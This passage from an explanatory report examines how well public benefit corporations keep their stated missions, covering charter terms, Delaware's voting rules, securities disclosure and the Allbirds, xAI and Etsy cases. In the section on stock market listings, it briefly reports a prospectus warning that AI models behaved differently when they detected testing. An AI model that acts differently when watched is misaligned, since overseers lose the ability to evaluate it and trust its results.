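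Law360's *Wilkerson v. Vital Farms, Inc. et al* (2026) describes a proposed class action, unrelated to hens, that shareholders filed in March 2026. They alleged that Vital Farms had misled them about new software that disrupted shipments to retailers, and that its stock fell as a result.

In a typical securities suit, a company says something false or leaves out something important, the price drops when the truth emerges, and people who bought at the higher price sue for the difference. A lie about the mission can lead to such a suit if investors care enough about the mission that the price falls when they learn the truth. But if a PBC quietly abandons its purpose and the stock rises on the higher profits, shareholders have no loss to recover, even if the company misled them.

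Vague promises carry less legal risk than specific ones. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective investors. Critics have since accused it of abandoning the motto, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. An investor would also struggle to prove them false. The same is true of a PBC's promise to "benefit humanity", but if a PBC promises to test every model for a named danger before release, investors can check whether it did.

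### Inspecting the company's records

Before suing, shareholders can ask to inspect company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. They can own any amount of stock, but they need a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing they have some basis to suspect. MPower's shareholders sued without asking for records, which the judge mentioned twice. Gibson Dunn reads the opinion as encouraging future plaintiffs to ask first.

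An inspection might have helped them considerably. If the minutes had shown hours of discussion about the deal's price and none about students, that would have supported their late claim that the committee had done no balancing.

Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and it now mostly covers formal records such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. A Halden shareholder could probably obtain the testers' report if someone had sent it to the board, but not the testers' emails warning their manager about it. The company can also require shareholders to keep what they learn confidential. The public may therefore find out only if a lawsuit follows, and then only what the court allows to be disclosed.

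### Does a stock market listing reveal more?

A company that sells shares to the public must follow disclosure rules much stricter than section 366. It must publish a prospectus that describes its business and the main risks to investors, and it must keep reporting after it lists. These rules apply whether or not the company is a PBC.

According to Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026), Anthropic warned in its preliminary prospectus that its models had behaved differently when they detected that someone was testing them, and that its monitoring did not cover every deployment. It also warned that it might no longer understand its own processes as its Claude models wrote most of its code. Section 366 would not have required Anthropic to tell the public any of this.

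A false statement in a prospectus is also riskier for a company than one in a report that only shareholders see. Investors who bought in the offering can sue for their losses without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic's founders wrote in the prospectus that the company had held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Investors could try to prove this claim false because it describes past events.

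According to Ortutay, Gadinis thinks this pressure to be open could be as powerful as the mechanisms in Anthropic's corporate structure. Many people will question a listed company, and it will answer partly because securities law requires it and partly because it wants investors' trust. The argument is convincing as far as information goes, because a PBC's shareholders may wait two years for a statement on terms the board has chosen, while a listed company's investors get regular reports under rules that a regulator enforces.

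But securities law covers what matters to investors, who may not mind harm to other people. Halden estimated that launching early would cost it nothing overall, even after accounting for lawsuits and bad publicity. If the estimate is right, the danger to hospitals matters little to shareholders, however serious it is for patients, and Halden's lawyers might conclude that it need not disclose the details. More disclosure also does not give patients a right to sue, though it may help journalists, customers and lawmakers put pressure on the company.

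One possible remedy is to write disclosure rules specifically for companies with a public purpose. *Rising to Their Full Potential* (Horton, 2019) argues for a uniform system under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. It also considers the objections that this would burden the SEC, that existing securities law might be enough, that companies would face extra costs, and that social disclosures are hard to write and interpret. The last objection is the most serious for AI companies, because nobody has an accepted measure of whether an AI model has benefited humanity, whereas investors broadly agree on how to measure profit.

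Gadinis considers the monitoring and reporting of failures to be Anthropic's weak point, because companies in trouble often suppress what they know. At the insurer Equity Funding, the energy trader Enron, the bank Lehman Brothers and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, insiders knew about the problems well before outsiders did. All except FTX were listed companies and already had to disclose such problems to investors.

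## What the charters of listed companies promise

By default, Delaware's statute does not require a PBC's directors to rank its purpose above profit, and the board can remove the purpose with the approval of a simple majority of the shares. Dammann concludes that these defaults give little assurance that a company will stay committed to its purpose. Founders who want a firmer commitment have to write it into the charter. They can state the purpose precisely enough for outsiders to tell whether the company is following it. They can also add terms that make the purpose hard to remove or that protect directors who defend it.

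### Purposes too vague to check

The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon collected the charters of fourteen Delaware PBCs for *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021). Four came from the only PBCs then listed: Laureate, Lemonade, Vital Farms and Veeva. The other ten came from the PBCs that had raised the most venture capital, which the professors considered most likely to go public next.

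The researchers read each company's stated purpose and asked whether shareholders could learn from it how the company meant to operate and which goals came first, and whether anyone could use it to monitor the company's conduct. They describe no scoring scheme, but they reprint thirteen of the purposes so readers can check their judgment.

Only one purpose seemed to them objectively measurable, "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds", which belongs to MPower, the student lender whose rescue led to the 2026 court ruling. Someone with access to the loan records could count how many borrowers came from poor families.

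Veeva's purpose is much broader. The software company promises products that "help make the industries we serve more productive" and high-quality jobs in the places where it operates. Almost any successful maker of business software could claim the same. Laureate's purpose is to benefit society by offering diverse education programs, as its board thinks appropriate. This mostly describes the business it was already in.

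Vital Farms lists six public benefits without ranking them. They include ethically produced food and good care of animals and land, but also "bringing joy to our customers" and "forging an enduring profitable business". The last is a strange choice, because the legal definition of a public benefit excludes gains to shareholders as shareholders. It would also let a board that spent less on its hens to protect profits cite one public benefit as its reason for neglecting another.

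Lemonade's charter purpose is to offer insurance "where charitable giving is a core feature". Fisch and Davidoff Solomon include this purpose in their appendix, but they are too hard on Lemonade when they ask whose love it is seeking. Their question is about a less concrete goal, to be the world's most loved insurance company, which they took from a news article. Lemonade keeps a flat fee from its customers' premiums, pays claims from the rest and gives what is left to charities that the customers choose. In 2019 it gave $631,000, or about 1 percent of its revenue. But the charter sets no minimum, so a shareholder could not easily show that 1 percent, or even 0.1 percent, was too little.

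Some of the private companies' purposes also seem easier to check than the two professors allow. Meow Wolf must employ artists to create immersive exhibits, and a visitor could see whether it does. Still, their main finding holds for most of the charters they reprint. They conclude that the purposes are mostly too vague to carry legal weight or reliably constrain conduct, and that listed PBCs will probably operate much like ordinary companies.

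A measurable purpose can still be easy to meet. MPower's sets no minimum number of loans and no limit on interest rates, so the company could lend to a few poor students on harsh terms and still comply. A measurable purpose also has no effect unless someone invokes it. When MPower's shareholders sued over the rescue, they did not mention the charter purpose in their complaint, even though it was the easiest in the sample to check.

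Vagueness also weakens one test of whether a company has kept its mission, which is whether the purpose in its charter is unchanged. An unchanged purpose is good evidence only if it was specific to begin with. Veeva could abandon one social goal and take up another without changing its charter. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon call this purpose drift, and they worry about employees, customers and others who dealt with a company because of priorities it later drops.

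The leading AI companies' purposes do no better by these criteria. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Both name everyone as the beneficiary, which gives a board little help when a new model would benefit some people and harm others. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first in safety and security decisions, but they still have to decide what it requires. Neither purpose includes a measure of success. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and ensuring that everyone shares AI's benefits, but the company chose these goals itself and could presumably change them without a shareholder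 vote. Anthropic has already changed its purpose once. According to Willison (2026), a software developer, the 2021 charter included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". It is hard to think of a decision that one version would allow and the other would forbid.

### Terms that protect the purpose

A company with a vague purpose can still make that purpose hard to remove. Dammann read the charters of the nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023 to find out how many made their purpose hard to remove.

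He then compared the PBCs with ordinary corporations, because many terms that protect a board are common everywhere and are weak evidence of a company's mission. He had financial data for seventeen of the nineteen PBCs. He matched each of these with twenty ordinary Delaware corporations that had traded for the same number of years and were closest to it in total assets. That gave him 340 ordinary charters, or 359 with the nineteen PBC charters, and he coded them all by hand. For each PBC he used the charter in force in the year it first traded as a PBC.

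The most direct protection is a supermajority requirement, under which more than a simple majority of the shares, often two-thirds, must approve a change. Only four of the nineteen PBCs required a supermajority to change their purpose or give up their PBC status. Thirteen of the other fifteen did require one to change other parts of their charters.

Nine of the nineteen had dual-class shares, which give some shareholders, usually the founders, more votes per share than others. Founders with enough votes can block attempts to remove the purpose, but they can also remove it themselves. Dammann reports that dual-class shares were somewhat more common among PBCs than among the ordinary companies, though the difference was not statistically significant. His averages for this comparison, 94 percent and 81 percent, also do not match his count of nine in nineteen, so the comparison deserves little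 weight. In its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic also described several share classes, including one that would give its founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters.

Of the nineteen PBCs, two had both of these protections, nine had only one, and eight had neither. None had a term that would help shareholders sue to enforce the purpose, such as a promise to pay their legal costs.

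Dammann also coded eleven terms that protect directors from lawsuits or from shareholders' votes. The table shows what share of the seventeen matched PBCs, and what share of the ordinary corporations, have each term in their charters.

| Charter term | Protects directors from | PBCs | Ordinary corporations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits directors' personal liability | Lawsuits | 100% | 100% |
| Makes the company cover directors' legal costs where the law leaves it a choice | Lawsuits | 35% | 45% |
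| Makes the company advance directors' legal expenses | Lawsuits | 35% | 36% |
| Makes the company buy liability insurance for directors | Lawsuits | 0% | 0% |
| Names an exclusive court for shareholder suits | Lawsuits | 82% | 69% |
| Staggers directors' terms | Votes | 76% | 77% |
| Fixes the board's size or lets only the board set it | Votes | 88% | 87% |
| Requires a supermajority to remove directors | Votes | 82% | 82% |
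| Lets the board adopt bylaws | Votes | 100% | 100% |
| Requires a supermajority for shareholders to change bylaws | Votes | 71% | 67% |
| Restricts shareholders from acting in writing without a meeting | Votes | 88% | 87% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Apart from the paragraph on purpose, a listed PBC's charter looks much like any other company's.

Some of these provisions could still help a mission. If directors serve staggered three-year terms, only about a third of them face election each year, and shareholders can't remove the others without cause. An activist investor would usually need to win at two annual meetings to take over the board, which gives directors time to defend an unpopular decision. But staggered terms also protect directors who neglect the company's public purpose. Every one of these PBCs also limits its directors' liability, and the threat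 of greater liability might have made them take the balancing duty more seriously.

### Signals outside the charter

Dammann looked at several other ways companies can show commitment. Directors of PBCs were similar in age and education to those of the ordinary companies. PBCs also scored no better on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors use to compare companies' conduct. They averaged 0.30, against 0.34 for the ordinary companies, though only nine of the seventeen PBCs had a rating.

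Dammann did find two financial differences. The PBCs paid lower dividends relative to their assets, and their debts averaged 12 percent of assets, compared with 24 percent at the ordinary companies. He suggests that PBCs may be keeping money for their social goals, but calls this conjecture. A simpler explanation is that many of these companies were losing money and had little to pay out.

Certification was more common. Of the seventeen PBCs still listed at the end of 2023, nine were certified by B Lab and three more had certified subsidiaries. Dammann finds that sixteen of the nineteen used certification, dual-class shares, supermajority requirements or some combination of them. He takes this as a reason to worry less that companies adopt the form merely to look good.

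Only a supermajority requirement protects a company's purpose against whoever controls the company, and four of the nineteen listed companies had one. A company can let its B Corp certification lapse, as Etsy did, and dual-class shares protect whatever the founders want.

### Do the companies need better lawyers?

Dammann thinks inexperience may explain some of the weak charters. Most of the law firms that helped PBCs go public had never worked on such a deal. For each company, he counted how many earlier PBC listings its law firm had worked on, for either the company or the banks selling the shares. He tested whether this number predicted whether the charter had a supermajority requirement for the mission or dual-class shares.

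Each earlier deal was associated with a 9.4-percentage-point higher chance that the charter had one of the two. The result was statistically significant and held when he accounted separately for the year, the type of listing and B Lab certification.

But nineteen companies is a very small sample for this kind of analysis, and their lawyers' experience explained only about 13 percent of the variation among them. One firm, Latham & Watkins, worked on seven of the deals, and no other firm worked on more than three. Any company whose lawyers had worked on more than two earlier deals must therefore have been a Latham client. The pattern could reflect that firm's habits, or the kind of founders who hire it, as much as what lawyers learn from practice. Founders also have reasons to want dual-class shares that are unrelated to a mission.

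Inexperience also does not easily explain why the thirteen companies that used supermajority requirements elsewhere in their charters did not use one for their purpose, since their lawyers clearly knew how to write one. The lawyers may have copied a standard list of protected terms without thinking to add the purpose, in which case experience would help. Or their clients may have wanted to keep the purpose easy to change.

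### Require more, or wait

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon want each listed PBC to choose a primary purpose that outsiders can measure against public standards, and to say which goals come first when they conflict. Their examples include reducing workplace accidents, keeping a net-zero carbon footprint and lending more to minority-owned businesses. They suggest that the law could require such a purpose.

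They also want someone to be able to enforce it. They consider making it easier for small shareholders to sue but still not allowing damages, so that lawyers would have less reason to bring weak cases. They also consider giving workers or other affected groups votes or board seats, and letting a public authority bring cases. They see problems with several of these options. Shareholders may prefer profit to the purpose, and state attorneys general rarely act even against charities, which they already oversee.

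The charter of Clearbrook, the invented maker of water filters that closed its basic line, promised wider access to safe water. If it had set a more precise purpose, such as selling at least 300,000 basic filters a year in poor districts, the board could not have closed the line without breaking or amending the charter. A shareholder who sued could have relied on the sales figures instead of having to prove that the directors had balanced competing interests badly.

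If those districts got piped water a few years later, Clearbrook would have to keep making filters that nobody needed until its shareholders agreed to change the charter. An AI company could run into this problem much sooner, because a safety test that is hard for today's models may reveal little about next year's. It might do better to write a procedure into its charter, such as testing by outsiders before every release, and leave the choice of tests to experts.

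Dammann emphasizes the drawbacks of binding a company to a mission. Investors and customers may lose interest in a cause, leaving the company tied to a purpose that no longer attracts money. Charter terms that make it easier to sue can invite frivolous lawsuits, and terms that protect a board can also protect lazy directors. Even a supermajority requirement lets a minority of shareholders demand favors in return for approving a change the company needs.

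He therefore advises lawmakers to wait. Listed PBCs have existed only since 2017, and they are still trying out different terms. If they settle on strong commitments on their own, he argues, new laws will be unnecessary, and if they don't, lawmakers will at least know more about which terms work. He also doubts that one rule would suit every company, since professional investors can study a charter while shoppers may find a certificate more useful. He is even more wary of a federal law, which would stop states from experimenting and be hard to reverse.

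Dammann could accept much of what Fisch and Davidoff Solomon propose if companies did it voluntarily, but they disagree over whether enough companies would. He is right that a badly designed rule could do harm, since nobody yet knows which terms protect a mission best. But lawmakers can learn from waiting only if new PBCs keep listing, and by his own count, new listings fell from ten in 2021 to five in 2022 and one in 2023. Investors may also pay less for shares in a company that has firmly promised to give up profit, so founders have a reason to keep their charters loose, and the people the purpose is meant to help have no part in the bargain between founders and investors.

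A precise purpose would also give shareholders who dislike its cost a stronger reason to vote to remove it. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon therefore propose combining it with real limits on a PBC's ability to convert back to an ordinary corporation.

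## How a company gives up the status

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon want to make it harder for a listed PBC to become an ordinary corporation, but Delaware has made it easier. The state once required two-thirds of every class of shares to approve the change, and it now requires a simple majority. A company can also give up its purpose without a vote on the purpose itself.

### Four routes out

A company can give up the status most directly by amending its charter. The board proposes deleting the public benefit from the charter, shareholders vote, and the company files the change with the state. Its directors then have the same duties as directors of an ordinary corporation. Because the board must propose the amendment, shareholders who want to drop the status against the board's wishes must first replace the directors.

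A company can also give up the status through a merger. The PBC's shareholders exchange their shares for cash or stock in an ordinary company, and the new owner runs the business as it likes.

A PBC can also sell its business and keep only the money. The purpose in its charter binds the corporation, not its property, so the buyer doesn't have to pursue that purpose unless the sale contract requires it. The seller is still a PBC, but it may have no means left to pursue its purpose.

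In bankruptcy, creditors come before shareholders. A court can approve a sale of the whole business without a shareholder vote, and a reorganization plan can give the company a new charter and new owners. Those owners are often lenders who never chose to invest in the mission.

### From two-thirds to a simple majority

Delaware's original PBC law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47* (2013), made it harder for a company to become a PBC than to stop being one. It also gave appraisal rights to shareholders who had not agreed to the company becoming a PBC, so they could have a court set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it. Shareholders who objected to dropping a purpose did not get this right.

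*Senate Bill 75* (2015) lowered both voting thresholds and ended the separate vote for each class. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) lowered the thresholds again.

| In force from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one | Appraisal rights on becoming a PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2013 | 90% of each class, including nonvoting shares | Two-thirds of each class, including nonvoting shares | Yes |
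| 1 August 2015 | Two-thirds of all stock entitled to vote | Two-thirds of all stock entitled to vote | Yes, but with an exception for most listed companies |
| 16 July 2020 | Majority | Majority | No |

Until 2020, a company needed the same vote to change its public benefit purpose as to give up the status. *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), then section 363 of the Delaware Code, covered any amendment that would "delete or amend" the public benefit. The 2020 bill's summary mentions only conversions, but the bill repealed the whole rule. Section 363 now deals only with nonprofits, so a change of purpose also takes an ordinary majority vote.

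Suppose Clearbrook, the invented maker of water filters, has 80 million common shares and 20 million preferred shares, each with one vote. A clean-water charity owns 7 million of the preferred shares. Under the 2013 law, the charity could have blocked an exit on its own, because it held more than a third of one class. After 2015, it would have needed allies with another 26.4 million shares to bring their combined holding to more than a third of all shares. Today it would need allies with 43 million to bring the combined holding to half.

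Even the 2013 law left a large gap. The two-thirds vote applied to mergers that gave the PBC's shareholders stock in an ordinary company but, as worded, not to mergers that paid them in cash or to a sale of the business. A buyer with enough cash could take over the company with ordinary approval and then, as its only shareholder, delete its public benefit purpose. The old votes therefore gave little protection against a takeover, and that threat grows as a company gives up more profit for its mission.

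### The reasons for lowering the votes

The summaries attached to the two amending bills describe the new voting rules but do not give reasons for them. The reasons come mostly from law firms writing in 2020. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) welcomed the changes that made converting easier. An article on JD Supra, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, suggested that appraisal rights had deterred some companies from converting, because they might have to pay cash to every shareholder who objected. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) contrasted Delaware's lighter rules with those of states that require outside evaluations and public reports.

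These are all reasons to make it easier to become a PBC, but they don't explain why it should also be easier to stop being one. Delaware could have lowered the vote required to become a PBC and left the vote required to give up the status unchanged.

The point about appraisal rights also has little to do with listed companies, because the 2015 amendment had already exempted them in most cases. Listed companies still needed a two-thirds vote, which was demanding because it was measured against all the stock entitled to vote, including shares whose owners never returned a ballot. If holders of 75 percent of the stock vote, approval by two-thirds of all shares requires 89 percent of the votes cast, while approval by a majority of all shares requires 67 percent.

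### Allbirds: from wool sneakers to AI computing

The shoe company Allbirds illustrates several of these routes. Founded in 2015, it sold wool sneakers that became popular with Silicon Valley workers, and its charter purpose was environmental conservation. It listed on the Nasdaq in 2021 at a value of more than $4 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds to Wind Down After Selling Assets for Just $39 Million* (2026) attributes its decline to product missteps and growing competition. By the end of 2025 it had an accumulated deficit of $562 million, and its market value later fell to around $20 million, according to Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching*.

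On 29 March 2026, Allbirds agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million, less than 1 percent of what the company was once worth. The buyer, American Exchange Group, manages brands such as Aerosoles. It would get the Allbirds name, the designs, the unsold shoes and many of the contracts, and would keep the brand going. Allbirds itself planned to close down.

Two weeks later, on 15 April, Allbirds changed its plan and announced that it would become an AI infrastructure company, buying specialized chips and renting out their computing power. Wahba (2026) pointed out in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* that the company had no experience in the field. Its shares still rose about 600 percent that afternoon. Intelligize attributes part of the rise to a short squeeze, in which investors who have bet against a stock must buy it as the price climbs.

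Allbirds said it had secured $50 million in financing. According to its *Schedule 14A Proxy Statement* (2026), which explained the plan to shareholders, the lender had provided $3.25 million and would add $2 million if shareholders approved the terms and the company met other conditions. The lender could choose whether to provide the remaining $44.75 million. It also had the right to appoint a chief operating officer. Allbirds used the initial money to buy servers, which it leased to another company for about $2.75 million over three years.

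Allbirds' board asked shareholders to delete the company's environmental purpose and make it an ordinary corporation. The sale contract barred the company from competing in footwear, so it could no longer pursue that purpose by making greener shoes, and the new business "would be less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation". The directors also cited the effect PBC status might have on raising money and the company's strategic choices.

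A company can change its business and remain a public benefit corporation. Allbirds could have kept its environmental purpose and tried to run its servers on clean power, or adopted a new purpose that suited a computing company. The directors still had the balancing duty when they made the proposal, but the reasons they gave concern strategy and financing and include no estimate of how the change would affect the environment.

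### The vote of 3 June 2026

Allbirds shareholders could approve the sale of the shoe business with a simple majority, but deleting the company's public benefit purpose required two-thirds of all the votes, more than Delaware's default.

Allbirds had 6,220,796 Class A shares with one vote each and 2,540,381 Class B shares with ten votes each, for a total of 31.6 million votes. The two-thirds requirement therefore came to about 21.1 million. Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the result on the charter amendment:

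| | Votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| For | 26,898,660 | 85.1% |
| Against | 28,038 | 0.1% |
| Abstained | 8,315 | Under 0.1% |
| Not cast | About 4,690,000 | 14.8% |

The higher requirement made no difference, because the company's directors and executives could have met it alone. They included the two founders and a partner in Maveron, the venture capital firm with the largest block of votes. The group held 21.6 million votes, or 68 percent, including Maveron's stock but excluding options. If the whole group voted in favor, about half of the remaining votes were also cast in favor and almost all the rest were not cast.

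Only people who owned shares on 13 April, two days before the AI announcement, could vote. Anyone who bought the stock because of the new plan had no say on it. The voters were existing shareholders in a failing shoe company whose stock had just become much more valuable because of the AI plan.

Allbirds filed the amendment in Delaware on 15 June, according to Asianet Newsable, and its lender raised the limit on the financing to $100 million. Two days later the company announced a new name, Smartbird, and a new chief executive, Nadia Carlsten, formerly of Amazon's cloud business, Reuters reported in *Allbirds rebrands as Smartbird in AI pivot* (2026).

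Investors' excitement faded quickly. Shares closed at $6.22 on 7 May and had fallen below $4 by mid-June. They rose 39 percent on the day of the renaming, according to Fortune (2026). By the autumn, the data service Boardroom Alpha listed Smartbird's market value as $28 million and its one-year shareholder return as -68 percent.

### The listing or the business?

Allbirds fails two of the three tests of a kept mission because it gave up both its PBC status and its purpose. The failure of its shoe business explains this much better than stock market pressure does. The losses came first, and the company proposed deleting the purpose only after agreeing to sell the business that served it. Nothing in the proxy statement's account of the decision suggests that investors had told a healthy company to stop spending on the environment. A private shoe company with the same losses would also have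 had to sell or close.

Going public may have hurt the company earlier, by giving it the money and the incentive to grow faster than demand for its shoes while it was still young. This is conjecture, and product missteps and competition could explain the losses on their own.

The listing had a clearer effect on what happened after the sale. If Allbirds had closed down as it first planned, its purpose would have lasted as long as the company did. The board argued instead that shareholders would benefit from keeping stock that traded on Nasdaq. A listed company with almost no business is still useful because a new venture can use it to reach public investors without an offering of its own. In April, those investors immediately rewarded the switch to AI, and the proposal to drop the environmental purpose did not deter them.

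The third test, whether the company gave up profit for its purpose, is harder to apply here. Allbirds lost a great deal of money while it was a PBC, but a company can lose money without giving up profit to protect the environment. Some of its costs may have come from greener materials, though the size of its losses does not show how much. The case is therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would treat a costly purpose at a thriving company.

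### xAI: an exit that nobody announced

Elon Musk's AI company xAI gave up the same kind of status without any public process. Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Peterson's report, *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, made the structure widely known. The company's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall, and Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report on its impact, according to The Decoder.

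xAI, then a private company, had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it. The news came out only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on filings with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was fighting OpenAI in court at the time, accusing it of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. Culey's *The scoop on public benefit corporations* reports that in May 2025, Musk's lawyer filed a complaint that still called xAI a public benefit corporation.

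Anyone could have found the change in the public filings, but nobody reported it for about fifteen months. A missing yearly report would not have revealed it, since few benefit corporations had published the required reports in the early years of the legal form.

Outsiders could see far more at Allbirds than at xAI. Seven weeks before the vote, Allbirds announced that it intended to drop its public benefit purpose. Its proxy statement set out the board's reasons, the exact changes to the charter, the vote required and the number of shares each director held. The day after the meeting, the company published the vote count. None of the reports on xAI says why it gave up the status, who approved the decision or whether anyone objected.

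Federal securities law accounts for most of this difference. A listed company must ask its shareholders for their votes publicly, so customers, employees and journalists learn of the plan while there is still time to protest. A protest might work at a company that depends on its reputation. At Allbirds there was little left to protest about by then, because the shoes and the brand were going to someone else.

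### Should it be easy to leave?

Companies may adopt public benefit status more readily if they know they can give it up. A board considering conversion can't be sure how investors, lenders or customers will react, and if the decision is hard to reverse, the cautious choice is not to convert. On this argument, a strict exit rule would protect the missions of a few determined companies but keep out many others, some of which might have converted as an experiment and then stayed.

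The timing of the first conversions by listed companies fits this argument. None had converted before Delaware lowered the vote required to convert in July 2020, and Veeva did so six months later. But Veeva's shareholders were nearly unanimous, so the change might well have passed under the old rule. The number of newly listed PBCs also jumped in 2021, but that was an exceptionally busy year for listings of every kind. Most of these companies had been PBCs before they listed, and a private company with a few shareholders can usually get two-thirds of the votes easily. The lower vote required to give up the status may have reassured some of them, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the boom in listings.

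Easy exit also helps when a company's purpose no longer makes sense. Allbirds had agreed not to compete in shoes, so forcing it to keep a purpose written for a shoe company would have done little for the environment.

The objection to easy exit is that the law lets shareholders vote away a form meant to resist their pressure. Keeping the basic filters would lower Clearbrook's market value by $80 million, or 80 cents for each of its 100 million shares. A shareholder who cares only about returns would therefore gain if Clearbrook dropped its purpose and closed the line. The promise matters most when the purpose is expensive, which is also when shareholders gain the most by removing it.

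A promise that a majority can revoke still has some force. The directors have to propose the change, and they may refuse. The process takes weeks, and at a listed company it happens in public. These obstacles could keep a company from abandoning its purpose over a brief fall in the share price, but they probably wouldn't stop investors who are patient enough to replace the board.

A strict exit rule would deter some companies from becoming PBCs, as defenders of easy exit argue. But customers and employees learn the least from the promises of companies that would join only if a majority of shareholders could release them. A larger number of PBCs is a weak measure of success if many intend to keep the status only while pursuing their purpose requires little sacrifice.

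Delaware could keep the majority vote for becoming a PBC and restore the two-thirds vote for giving up the status. That would help at companies with widely scattered shareholders, where a committed minority could block an exit. It would not help at a company like Allbirds, where insiders held two-thirds of the votes. The rule would also have to cover cash mergers and sales of the business, or a buyer could use one of those to avoid the two-thirds vote.

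## How investors put pressure on a mission

Investors who find a PBC's purpose too expensive can press for changes in policy while leaving the purpose in the charter. The balancing duty gives directors so much discretion that new directors, or current ones worried about investor pressure, can abandon a costly policy without changing the company's legal status. Investors can elect new directors, campaign against the current ones or sell to a buyer with other plans. They also influence the company through executives' pay and the price of new capital.

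### Electing the board

Shareholders of a listed company elect directors at its annual meeting. Usually the board nominates one candidate for each open seat, and each runs unopposed. A shareholder who wants a change can start a proxy contest by nominating rival candidates and asking other shareholders to vote for them.

Suppose the board of Halden, the invented AI company, decides to delay releasing its model for six months to protect hospitals, giving up $300 million. An investor then runs candidates who promise faster launches, and they win most of the seats. The new directors have the same balancing duty as the old ones, but they can still lawfully launch the model if they study the testers' report first.

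The PBC form changes what directors may consider, but shareholders still elect them. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) point out that shareholders of a PBC have the same powers as those of an ordinary company, and say this should reassure investors who fear that a board will favor the purpose too much. Those powers should also worry the people the purpose is meant to help.

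### Activist campaigns

Activist investors often get what they want without a proxy contest. A fund buys a few percent of the shares, writes to the board privately and publishes its criticism if the board resists. Directors may agree to the fund's demands if they expect to lose a vote.

A PBC's board can tell investors that the law requires it to weigh the company's purpose, but the law does not prevent shareholders from replacing the directors. Etsy and Danone, two listed companies with social missions, both replaced their chief executives after campaigns by investors with small stakes. Neither was a US PBC, so these cases illustrate the pressure without showing how a PBC's board would have responded.

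### Etsy loses its chief executive and its certificate

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, listed on Nasdaq on 16 April 2015. It had held B Lab's certificate since 2012, but it was a traditional Delaware corporation, as The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy* explained. B Lab gave certified companies four years to become benefit corporations after their state passed a law creating that legal form.

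Etsy therefore had to convert to a PBC or lose the certificate, and it warned in its prospectus that losing it could harm its reputation (Posner 2015). Todd Johnson, a lawyer quoted by ImpactAlpha, said that founders wanted to keep the certificate but investors were nervous about the right to sue in the PBC statute.

In early 2017, Etsy's revenue was still growing, but its costs were growing faster. It lost $421,000 in the first quarter, compared with a profit of $1.2 million a year earlier. Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2 percent of the shares, had already complained to the board. According to *Activism* (Jenkins, 2017), the fund's founder, Seth Wunder, wrote in March about the falling share price and an apparent "lack of cost discipline", and wrote again in April.

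On 2 May the fund published its letters and called on Etsy to consider selling itself. It estimated that Etsy would fetch $15.50 a share in an immediate sale and could be worth $30 with better management, according to Fortune's *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way* (2017). The shares traded at $11.32 that morning. The fund also wanted Etsy to separate the roles of chairman and chief executive, end directors' staggered terms and let shareholders call special meetings, Digital Commerce 360 reported.

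Hours later, Etsy announced it was laying off 80 people, about 8 percent of its staff, and replacing its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, a director. Fred Wilson, another director, became chairman. Wilson had co-founded Union Square Ventures, an early investor in Etsy. Union Square Ventures' *B Corporation*, a post praising Etsy's certificate, had argued that the best steward of a network would create value for all its participants "instead of solely for its shareholders".

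The pressure on Etsy continued. *Will Etsy Be Able to Find a Buyer at the Right Price?* (Ogg, 2017) reported on 16 May that two private equity firms, TPG and Dragoneer, had disclosed stakes of 4.3 and 3.7 percent and wanted to discuss "strategic alternatives", which usually means a sale. In June, Etsy announced more layoffs, bringing the year's cuts to about 230 people, or 22 percent of its workforce, according to *Etsy Is Reorganizing Its Workforce, Which Includes More Layoffs* (King, 2017).

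In November, Silverman announced that Etsy would give up the certificate because converting was "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies". He added that Etsy's existing structure gave it enough flexibility to pursue its mission, according to the full statement in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*. Fortune (2018) reported that the company was worth more than $3 billion by March 2018.

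The three investors together held about 10 percent of Etsy, and the board replaced Dickerson without a shareholder vote. It had probably decided to replace him before the letters became public, since boards rarely choose a new chief executive that quickly, but Wunder had been pressing it privately since March. The activists' role in the loss of the certificate is less clear. Jenkins, summarizing a Bloomberg Businessweek article, wrote that Etsy had been unlikely to convert even before the campaign.

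PBC status would have been harder to lose than Etsy's certificate, which the company lost by letting a deadline pass. To give up PBC status, a board must propose the change and win a shareholder vote. But a PBC's board could still have lawfully replaced the chief executive and cut the same jobs. NextBillion's *Etsy made mistakes* (2017) argued that the company's commitment to social responsibility was not one of them. The activists complained mainly about costs in general, so the case does not show how much Etsy had been giving up for its mission.

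### Danone keeps its status and removes its chief executive

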